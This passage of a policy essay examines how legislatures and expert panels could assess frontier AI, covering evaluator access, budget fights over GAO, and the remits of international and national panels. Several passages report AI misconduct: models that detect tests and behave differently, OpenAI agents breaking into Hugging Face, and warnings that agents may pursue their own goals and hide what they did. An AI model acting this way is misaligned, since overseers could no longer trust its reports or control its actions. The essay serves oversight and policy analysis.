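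GAO could hardly have done much more with the support Congress gave it. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment to give GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre. That year a Senate committee told GAO to take on only assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported and that dealt with significant national issues. Congress funded the work from 2008 but gave GAO no direction on it in the spending reports for 2011 to 2014. GAO told EPTA that it could manage at most two reports a year, given the demand and its staffing.

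Congress also had fewer people of its own to read such reports. The National Academy of Public Administration found in 2019 that committee staff had fallen by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015. STAA, created in 2019, was the first large attempt to rebuild what Congress had lost.

### The cuts proposed in 2025 and 2026

STAA's future now depends on a fight over GAO as a whole. In 2025 GAO avoided a proposed 40 per cent cut, and its funding stayed roughly level. But more than 120 employees took early retirement or a payment to leave, and about 45 more had applied to do so by spring 2026, according to FedScoop. GAO's acting head told the House that the losses might delay the start of new work for any committee. She still listed science and technology among GAO's priorities.

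In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut GAO's funding by 25 per cent. In November Senate Republicans published a draft that would instead raise it by almost 6 per cent, to $860 million, the amount GAO had requested (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). GAO expected that amount to pay for only 3,210 full-time positions, about 10 per cent fewer than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and Congress may extend it again instead of settling GAO's budget.

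The argument is mainly about federal spending, not technology. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House budget office replies that GAO has no authority over it. The House bill would also stop the Comptroller General from suing the administration for withholding appropriated money, unless Congress specifically authorised the suit. The Senate draft contains no such ban.

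STAA is harder to single out than OTA was, but GAO's opponents threaten it too, and it could lose analysts in a deep cut to GAO's budget even if every member of Congress liked its reports. GAO's next permanent head could expand the team or break it up, so that appointment may matter as much as the budget. Heller reports that Republicans are trying to get someone confirmed before Democrats take power in the new Congress.

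## What assessing frontier AI requires: access, speed and expertise

Even with secure funding, STAA or a revived OTA would have trouble assessing frontier AI. A few companies hold the strongest models and most of the data about them. They release new models every few months and employ many of the people best able to evaluate them.

### What an assessor would need to see

OTA could demand information from federal agencies, but it needed a majority vote of its own board to subpoena a company. Those powers suited a study of missile defence, because the Pentagon held much of the evidence. They suit AI less well, and GAO has already had to assess generative AI without key technical information that developers did not share.

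A subpoena can produce documents and witnesses, but some facts about a model are not in any document until someone tests for them. An assessor may need to question an unreleased model, compare versions saved at different points in its training, or search records of how it behaved inside the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in October 2026 that outside investigators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

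Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total.

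Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. An assessor with access to every file could therefore still draw the wrong conclusion. A disclosure law can overcome trade secrecy, but it cannot stop a model from behaving differently when tested. Rost rated his six cases alone and offers the pattern across them as a hypothesis. Still, an assessor who reads only a company's test results cannot tell whether the model behaved normally during the tests.

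### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with staff-like access under an agreed scope. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. It gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic is worried about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify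 it.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. But it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

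Anthropic says evaluators must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

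The terms also resulted from bargaining. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what embedded assessors could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in the Indian Express article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. One difficulty is that information a company regards as a trade secret, such as how it trained a model, may also be the best evidence of the model's risks.

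### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each organisation has a separate task, and the terms differ a good deal. The table compares these agreements with the one between METR and Anthropic.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | Six people; no company veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |
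| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
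| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but it also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing fact out of a report when conversation is the only source. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to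 assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded in the same report that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

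OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and these terms fall well short of it. thezvi also observes that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which a committee drafting a law on those practices would particularly want to know. The four tasks don't cover electricity use or effects on jobs either, so even with perfect access, these assessors would leave some of a legislature's main questions unanswered.

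### Whether a legislature could obtain such access

An assessment office could negotiate its own access, as METR has done with several competing companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR stated that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

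But companies can change voluntary terms. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level before it trained a model that needed the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had set general thresholds for the fourth level but had not defined the detailed warning signs it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy. An office that relied on voluntary access could likewise lose it just when a committee needed it.

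Congress could instead give its assessors a legal right to enter companies without an invitation. But companies would then start to see them as inspectors, which is what some industrialists had feared OTA would become. Employees might also speak less freely to people who reported to politicians.

A narrower right might be enough. Congress could entitle its office to read embedded assessors' unredacted reports and question the assessors, under secrecy rules. OTA worked in a similar way, since it had no laboratories and always relied on other people's measurements. The main risk is that companies would then admit fewer assessors or show them less, so Congress would probably also have to require companies to admit them.

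### The cryptography findings of 2026

Some findings are dangerous to publish. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

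*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that companies had been privately discussing their progress since the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The administration asked them to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether every company agreed to pause. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) interprets the joint statement as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI were still running tests.

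The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The disagreement depends largely on whether an adversary is more likely to discover a weakness or to steal it. If discovery is likely, a pause mainly leaves defenders less time, but if theft is likely, further research gives adversaries more to steal. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, but it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones.

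An assessment office could set out this choice for a committee, along with the drawbacks of restricting the work to fewer people, but only if it knew that the question existed. The joint statement describes close consultation with the government on what to disclose and when, and does not mention Congress. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If Congress learns of such decisions only from the press, it is in much the same position as in 1963, when its members complained of having to take the executive's science on faith.

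An office could give Congress a classified report and publish a version without the most sensitive chapters, as OTA did with missile defence. This could work for cryptography, because legislators do not need the mathematics of an attack to decide how quickly to replace vulnerable government systems or who should pay. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests the work is urgent.

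When chapters are withheld from a report, its readers have to trust the people who saw them. A recent example from cryptography suggests a partial remedy. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers separate theoretical results about post-quantum methods. When it published the papers on 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a body of respected specialists, issued a judgement that they contained no practical attack on the standards in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, considers the group's statement the important part of the story. An assessment office could ask a similar group, with security clearance, to check the material it had to withhold.

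Even limited sharing can lead to leaks. The day before the papers came out, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's work, posted the title in scrambled form. Someone had unscrambled it by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Cryptocurrency prices plunged that week and shares in cybersecurity companies soared, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. A draft assessment of such a subject could therefore be very valuable to speculators as well as spies. OTA's usual practice of sending drafts to a large and varied panel would be unsafe, and without it the office would lose some of the criticism that made its reports credible.

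### An 18-month study and the release of new models

If an office had begun a typical 18-month study of the most capable models when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its report would have come out in November 2026. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by late August 2025, three months into the study. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, the ninth month, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the fourteenth, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. By November, both companies were testing unreleased models that could find weaknesses in cryptography, and any chapter on what Claude Opus 4 could do would have been of only historical interest.

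Specialists are faster but answer narrower questions. METR published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, about five weeks after the model's release. Its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on whether models could dangerously automate AI research, appeared in May (METR, 2026). These reviews took between one and three months, even though METR already knew the subject and Anthropic had written the underlying reports.

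Many of a legislature's questions do not depend on the latest model. The periods in the table are rough judgements.

| Question | What the answer depends on | How long it should last |
|---|---|---|
| Can a model find serious flaws in software or cryptography? | The newest models and the tools people give them | Months |
| How much electricity does a typical task use? | Models, chips and how people use them | About a year |
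| Who should pay when an AI system causes damage? | Who can prevent the damage, and who can afford to insure against it | Years |
| How does automated supervision affect employees? | Managers' choices, labour law and bargaining | Years |
| Where should companies build data centres? | Land, water, the local grid and taxes | Years, with new demand forecasts |

OTA's work supports the distinction, since Congress still found its 1993 report on weapons useful after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

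The two kinds of question partly overlap. A rule that makes users liable for what they tell an AI agent to do becomes less fair as agents do more without being told to. An assessor could therefore name the development that would change the advice. The main report might make no recommendation but explain that one option works only while users can supervise their agents closely. The office could then ask evaluators every few months whether users still can, and send committees a short update if they can't.

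An office that already has suitable staff can also work quickly. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Germany, which kept its parliamentary office, was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT launched. A new office would take much longer because it would first have to hire staff.

### Recruitment, lobbying and conflicts of interest

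Congress cannot match the salaries and shares that AI companies offer. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no further direction. Staff who lack expertise often rely on company briefings. These may be accurate, but a committee that hears only from companies is unlikely to learn what the companies would prefer to leave out.

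Companies also have far more money for persuasion. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Not all of this spending was on AI, particularly at Meta and Google. But Google's total alone was more than a year's pay and benefits for GAO's whole science and technology team, which GAO's last published estimate put at about $15 million in 2020.

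Legislatures have a few ways to compete for technical staff. The UK exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. In the United States, the Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress place people with technical training in congressional offices, although critics say such schemes too often have links to the industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute broadly welcomes the fellowships but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself.

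Kosar also thinks a legislature's office can be useful without the very best researchers, because its staff only need to know much more than the average legislator. He is probably right about most of the subjects Congress deals with. Economists, labour specialists and energy engineers can study jobs and data centres, and AI companies are not the main employers of any of these professions. His argument is weaker for questions such as whether a model concealed its abilities during a test. Few people can judge that, and a merely well-informed analyst might miss the problem.

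Those few people often have conflicts of interest. A former employee may still own shares in the company, and a young researcher may hope to work there next. Evaluators can have conflicts too. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have declined, which counts in its favour, but a committee should still know about OpenAI's reported interest.

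The 1972 Act barred only OTA's director and deputy director from outside employment. An office assessing AI would need wider rules that cover shares, recent employers and job offers, and that also apply to contractors and panel members. Very strict rules would exclude most people with first-hand experience of frontier models. For outside advisers, the office could compromise by following OTA's practice of putting opponents on the same panel, provided it publishes their interests. But advisers from two rival AI companies would not balance each other, because both companies might oppose the same regulation.

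### Using AI to speed up assessment

An office short of experts and time might hand some of its work to AI. The Congressional Research Service has tried this on a fairly simple task, summarising bills. Over two years it tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*. The Service's director, Karen Donfried, asked Congress for $1.6 million a year to pay for more specialised, confidential models and five data scientists and developers.

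The result is weak evidence of what current AI can do. Donfried did not identify the six models, but in a two-year trial some of them must have been several generations old by the end. The Service planned to test ChatGPT, Claude and other leading products only in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Models that struggled to summarise a bill should not be treated as the same technology as models that find weaknesses in cryptography. The trial is better evidence of how slowly a legislature's own advisers can get new tools. Members and their staff already use them, and one representative's summary of an amendment reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

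The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is more recent and much closer to an assessor's work. The three researchers had so many records to examine that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. But without the agents, three people could not have covered so much material in the time they had.

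AI saves an analyst time only if checking its work is quicker than doing the work unaided. An analyst can quickly check a quotation that an AI system has found in 5,000 pages of testimony, but would need much longer to confirm that the system missed nothing important. An office could therefore start by using AI to search documents, compare drafts and find contradictions between witnesses. Its staff would still have to talk to the people affected, because an AI system cannot find evidence that nobody has recorded.

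Another problem is that an office assessing AI may use tools made by the developer it is reporting on. Rost warns that the system being assessed can become part of the assessment. If an analyst uses an OpenAI model to summarise evidence about OpenAI, readers may reasonably wonder what the summary left out. The analyst could repeat the task with a rival's model and read the original wherever the two summaries differed. But both models might miss the same things, so someone would also have to check a sample of the passages on which the summaries agreed.

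## Scientific panels and institutes that already advise on frontier AI

Since 2023 governments have set up several expert bodies to advise them on advanced AI. Legislators can read most of these bodies' work but seldom choose the topics, because the bodies mainly serve ministers, diplomats and regulators. A committee deciding who should pay when an AI agent causes damage may therefore find much about what agents can do but very little about liability.

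### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared account of the evidence on general-purpose AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, and 96 experts contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) updated it thirteen months later with help from more than 100 experts.

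Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The countries listed include China but not the United States. The advisers comment on drafts but cannot overrule the writers, and OTA treated its advisory panels in much the same way. Campaign groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also review the text.

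The report reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations. About a third of it covers ways of managing risk, such as technical safeguards and companies' safety frameworks. A legislature's advisers could use this material, but they would still have to turn it into policy options that fit their own country's laws.

The 2025 edition also covered environmental effects, bias, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition drops these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable models. It still covers labour-market effects, in about five pages. Bengio argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the United Nations' new panel can cover the broader subjects.

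A yearly report on frontier AI goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. One study, cited by the UN panel, found that the length of such tasks was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, agents would manage tasks three to eight times as long by the time the next edition came out. The team therefore publishes shorter updates between editions, such as the one announced in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

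General warnings can stay relevant longer than measurements. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio told a meeting in February 2026 that agents were reducing human oversight because they could work for long periods with access to credentials and the internet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within five months of that meeting.

The report depends on the goodwill of governments, above all Britain's. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the report would probably not continue in its present form without British support.

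### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer basis in a UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025). Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They publish one report a year, along with shorter briefs, and may not cover military uses of AI. The resolution calls for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" work, so the panel reports findings and gives little advice.

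The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Newsday reports that an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate. This objection is weak because the panel can only review research, although its reports inform an annual UN meeting on AI governance. American opposition still matters because companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models.

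#### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report (2026) about three months later. The report's scope, which includes jobs, the environment, human rights and child safety, is much broader than that of Bengio's other project. Panel members treated job quality as a separate subject and asked whether AI would raise productivity or reduce workers' skills and shift income to the owners of capital.

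The panel concluded that research did not yet show clearly how AI would affect labour markets. Employment had fallen in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish studies had found almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring. Most of the research also came from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so it may be of very little use to legislators elsewhere.

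The panel reported rising energy and water use, more electronic waste and pressure on mineral supplies. It found no standard way to measure these effects from mining materials to disposing of equipment. GAO had run into a similar problem in 2025. The panel plans a separate brief on the environment, but it cannot require companies to hand over data.

The report shows some signs of haste. Its summary claims that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but doesn't name a country. The economics chapter gives the figure as roughly 60 per cent of employment in the United States, and the starting year as 1940. The slip is minor, but reviewers with more time would probably have caught it.

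#### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The panel published its first brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The members concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, according to the announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They were more worried that current training methods could lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they had done. They distinguished what the incident had shown from what more capable agents might do later, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

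The brief identified failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A committee could use that list to question a developer. But the panel cannot inspect a company's systems itself and depends on what companies and outside investigators choose to share. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

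Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but people who work for AI companies may serve. Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, is one of the panel's 40 members. On the day the brief came out, she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also asked for a calmer discussion that day, so her view was not just her employer's. But readers of the panel's work should know that Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI and would have to follow any new rules.

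At its session opening in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel. The panel could run out of money before then. The resolution provided for support within the UN's existing resources, and the secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for contributions without which the panel could not have done its work.

### The European Union's scientific panel

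The EU's panel advises the bodies that enforce the AI Act, which are national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June. The panel does not advise the European Parliament, which helped to pass the Act.

Members of the EU panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The UN panel has no equivalent. The European Commission also expects the EU panel to advise on how to classify and evaluate models. The Commission held a special meeting of the EU panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models' behaviour, and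 AI systems that improve themselves.

This work is mainly about security and systemic risk. The experts' listed fields include cyberattacks, misuse and measuring computing power, but nothing specific to working conditions or energy use. The experts advise on how to test models, but doing the tests is not among their main duties.

The rules on independence are stricter than the UN's. Members may not work for a provider of AI models or have a contract with one, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. But many experts in this field work for organisations that evaluate models for the developers. The International AI Safety Report listed one member of the panel as an employee of Apollo Research, which now has an agreement with OpenAI. A rule about members' own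 contracts does not address their employers' agreements with developers, so the public declarations are useful.

Panel members also sign declarations of confidentiality. These may encourage companies and officials to speak freely, but members of parliament can't count on seeing the panel's advice. The panel is at least hard to abolish, because EU legislators would have to amend the AI Act, which requires it. The Commission could still weaken the panel by consulting it less or choosing less independent members when the two-year terms end.

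### The British and American institutes

The UK and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from the name. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

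The Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to MeriTalk, officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and setting standards. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on measurement. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House committee in early 2026 that CAISI should focus on standards. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, put more weight on testing, which he thought would give each industry's regulators the tools they needed.

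Obernolte also said the institute had performed many of the same functions under both names. Its published work since the name change includes a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American models, which also considered the effects on national security.

These two bodies have the best access to models of any that advise on frontier AI. Both have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2026 the US government went further and asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed what the model could do, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. It had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. The government took both steps on national security grounds, having dropped "safety" from its institute's name a year earlier.

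Both institutes belong to the executive. Ministers and officials decide which of the institutes' results to publish, and legislators have no right to request a test. The British institute does address policymakers publicly, and in December 2026 it warned them that methods of monitoring AI models were improving too slowly to keep up with the models, according to the news feed *AI safety* from AIAIAI.FYI.

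An executive can also reorganise or close such a body fairly easily. Obernolte wanted to put CAISI into statute because he thought it unhealthy for each new administration to create its own agency. His bill would protect the institute's existence but would not by itself make the institute an adviser to Congress.

### For and against a narrow remit

The best reason to give an institute a narrow remit is that few people can test frontier models. If it assigns some of them to study copyright, it has fewer left to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Companies may also be more willing to show unreleased models to security specialists than to an office that might use the visit to examine their employment practices.

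A narrow remit may also protect an institute politically. Rival parties can agree that nobody should use AI to make a biological weapon, but they disagree sharply about what counts as bias. However, OTA's troubles over missile defence suggest that even technical subjects can be politically risky.

Narrow remits do the most harm when each body leaves the same subjects to someone else. The International AI Safety Report left environmental effects to the UN panel, which then found that nobody was measuring them in a standard way. The institutes already run models on large numbers of tasks and could help by recording how much electricity each task uses. They also have evidence about employment. Their tests of how long an agent can work without supervision are mainly meant to judge its risks, but they also indicate which jobs the agent might take over.

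A testing institute can reasonably limit itself to security if another body has a broad remit and can use the institute's results. In the United States, GAO's science and technology team comes closest to that remit, but it doesn't have the testing institute's access.

### California's report and the law that followed

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. That month he asked three academics and policy experts to advise him on a better approach: Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and finished the report in June.

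*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles and takes no position on any bill. But it goes beyond neutral findings, favouring greater openness by developers, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It supports this advice with cases from other fields, including consumer products, energy and the early internet. OTA would normally have presented alternatives to each measure, including doing nothing. The report gave the governor a general direction he could act on, but less help in comparing the costs of different laws.

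The California Report on Frontier AI Policy openly leaves out AI's effects on work and the environmental effects of data centres, because the working group understood Governor Newsom's request to be about frontier models. California's legislators would still need advice on both subjects from somebody else, since the group had no permanent staff to provide it.

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who warn of dangers. All three provisions match main themes of the report. Senator Scott Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers in February, before the draft report came out, but he added the other two provisions in July, after the final version, and said that he was following the group's recommendations.

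California therefore offers better evidence of influence than most of OTA's work does. The legislature did not follow all of the advice. A version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. Timing probably explains much of the report's effect, since the governor had rejected one bill and wanted a basis for another. Bommasani and colleagues finished the report in nine months, much less time than a typical OTA study took.

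### The bodies compared

| Body | Client | What it provides | Work and environment | Tests unreleased models | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | Findings | Labour market; no environment since 2026 | No | The governments that support it, chiefly the UK |
| UN panel | UN member states | Findings | Both | No | The General Assembly |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Office and national authorities | Advice and formal warnings | Chiefly systemic risk | Advises on methods | EU legislators, by amending the AI Act |
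| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Tests and research | Chiefly security | Yes, by agreement | Ministers |
| CAISI | US executive agencies | Tests and standards | Chiefly security | Yes, by agreement | The administration, unless Congress protects it by law |
| California's expert group | The governor | Principles | Neither | No | Finished in 2025 |

None of the six works mainly for a legislature, and the two that test unreleased models are the most closely tied to an executive branch. The bodies also share people and sources. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and reviewed the draft of California's report. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers in California, also contributed to the 2026 safety report. The UN panel cites the 2026 safety report for some of its main points, including the "evidence dilemma", in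 which governments must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but legislators should not treat agreement between these bodies as independent confirmation.

### How far the climate panel is a model

People who propose an international panel on AI often take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, as their model. Its authors, mostly unpaid, review published research rather than doing their own. They also assess ways of reducing emissions and adapting to a warmer climate without telling governments which to choose. To that extent, they work much as OTA did.

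The main difference is that the IPCC serves nearly 200 governments, and a committee chair with a bill to amend can't ask it a question. A full round of its reports takes five to seven years, much longer than OTA's slowest studies. The IPCC can describe what carbon taxes do in general, but it can't say whether a particular parliament should exempt its farmers.

Government delegates also approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, and OPECST's cross-party votes have the same effect in France. But line-by-line approval also lets delegates soften sentences they dislike. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings of the UN's AI panel, so it can publish a brief within two months of an incident. However, governments have less of a stake in the result, and the United States voted against appointing the panel.

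Copying the IPCC is also difficult because companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier AI, whereas climate scientists can draw on temperature records and satellite measurements that are mostly public. A panel that only reviews published research may therefore miss the most important facts.

### What parliamentary offices have produced on AI

Parliamentary offices, by contrast, have begun their studies of AI with subjects their members already deal with. EPTA, the European network of these offices, devoted its 2024 report to AI and democracy. The British and American institutes do little work on this subject, but legislators have a direct interest in it because AI may affect their own elections.

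According to the UN panel's preliminary report, researchers found 82 deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. The report also cites experiments in which a model built to persuade shifted opposition voters' attitudes by up to 25 percentage points, though persuasive models tended to be less accurate. The effect in an election could be much smaller, because people in a laboratory have agreed to talk to the model and don't hear from the other side as they would in a campaign.

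Members also need advice on this subject from outside their own parties, because a party that uses AI well in its campaigns has a reason to oppose restrictions and its rivals have a reason to demand them. Staff who serve every party can at least describe the effects of a rule without knowing which party it will help at the next election.

EPTA's 2025 report was on the energy mix, and newer work by its members covers many uses of AI. The UK's POST has published a briefing on facial recognition in policing, and STOA, the European Parliament's office, has one on what would happen if companies put AI data centres in space. Another brief on EPTA's list is about how people adapt their jobs when they work with industrial robots.

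These subjects are closer to OTA's old work on offices and factories than to what the institutes test. A member of parliament can use a briefing on police cameras in a debate about police powers without knowing much about the newest models. Germany's TAB is now studying AI agents, which is harder because its analysts need to know what agents can currently do without supervision. TAB does not test frontier models itself, so for this its analysts depend on what developers and their evaluators publish.

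## Proposals to give legislatures their own advice on AI

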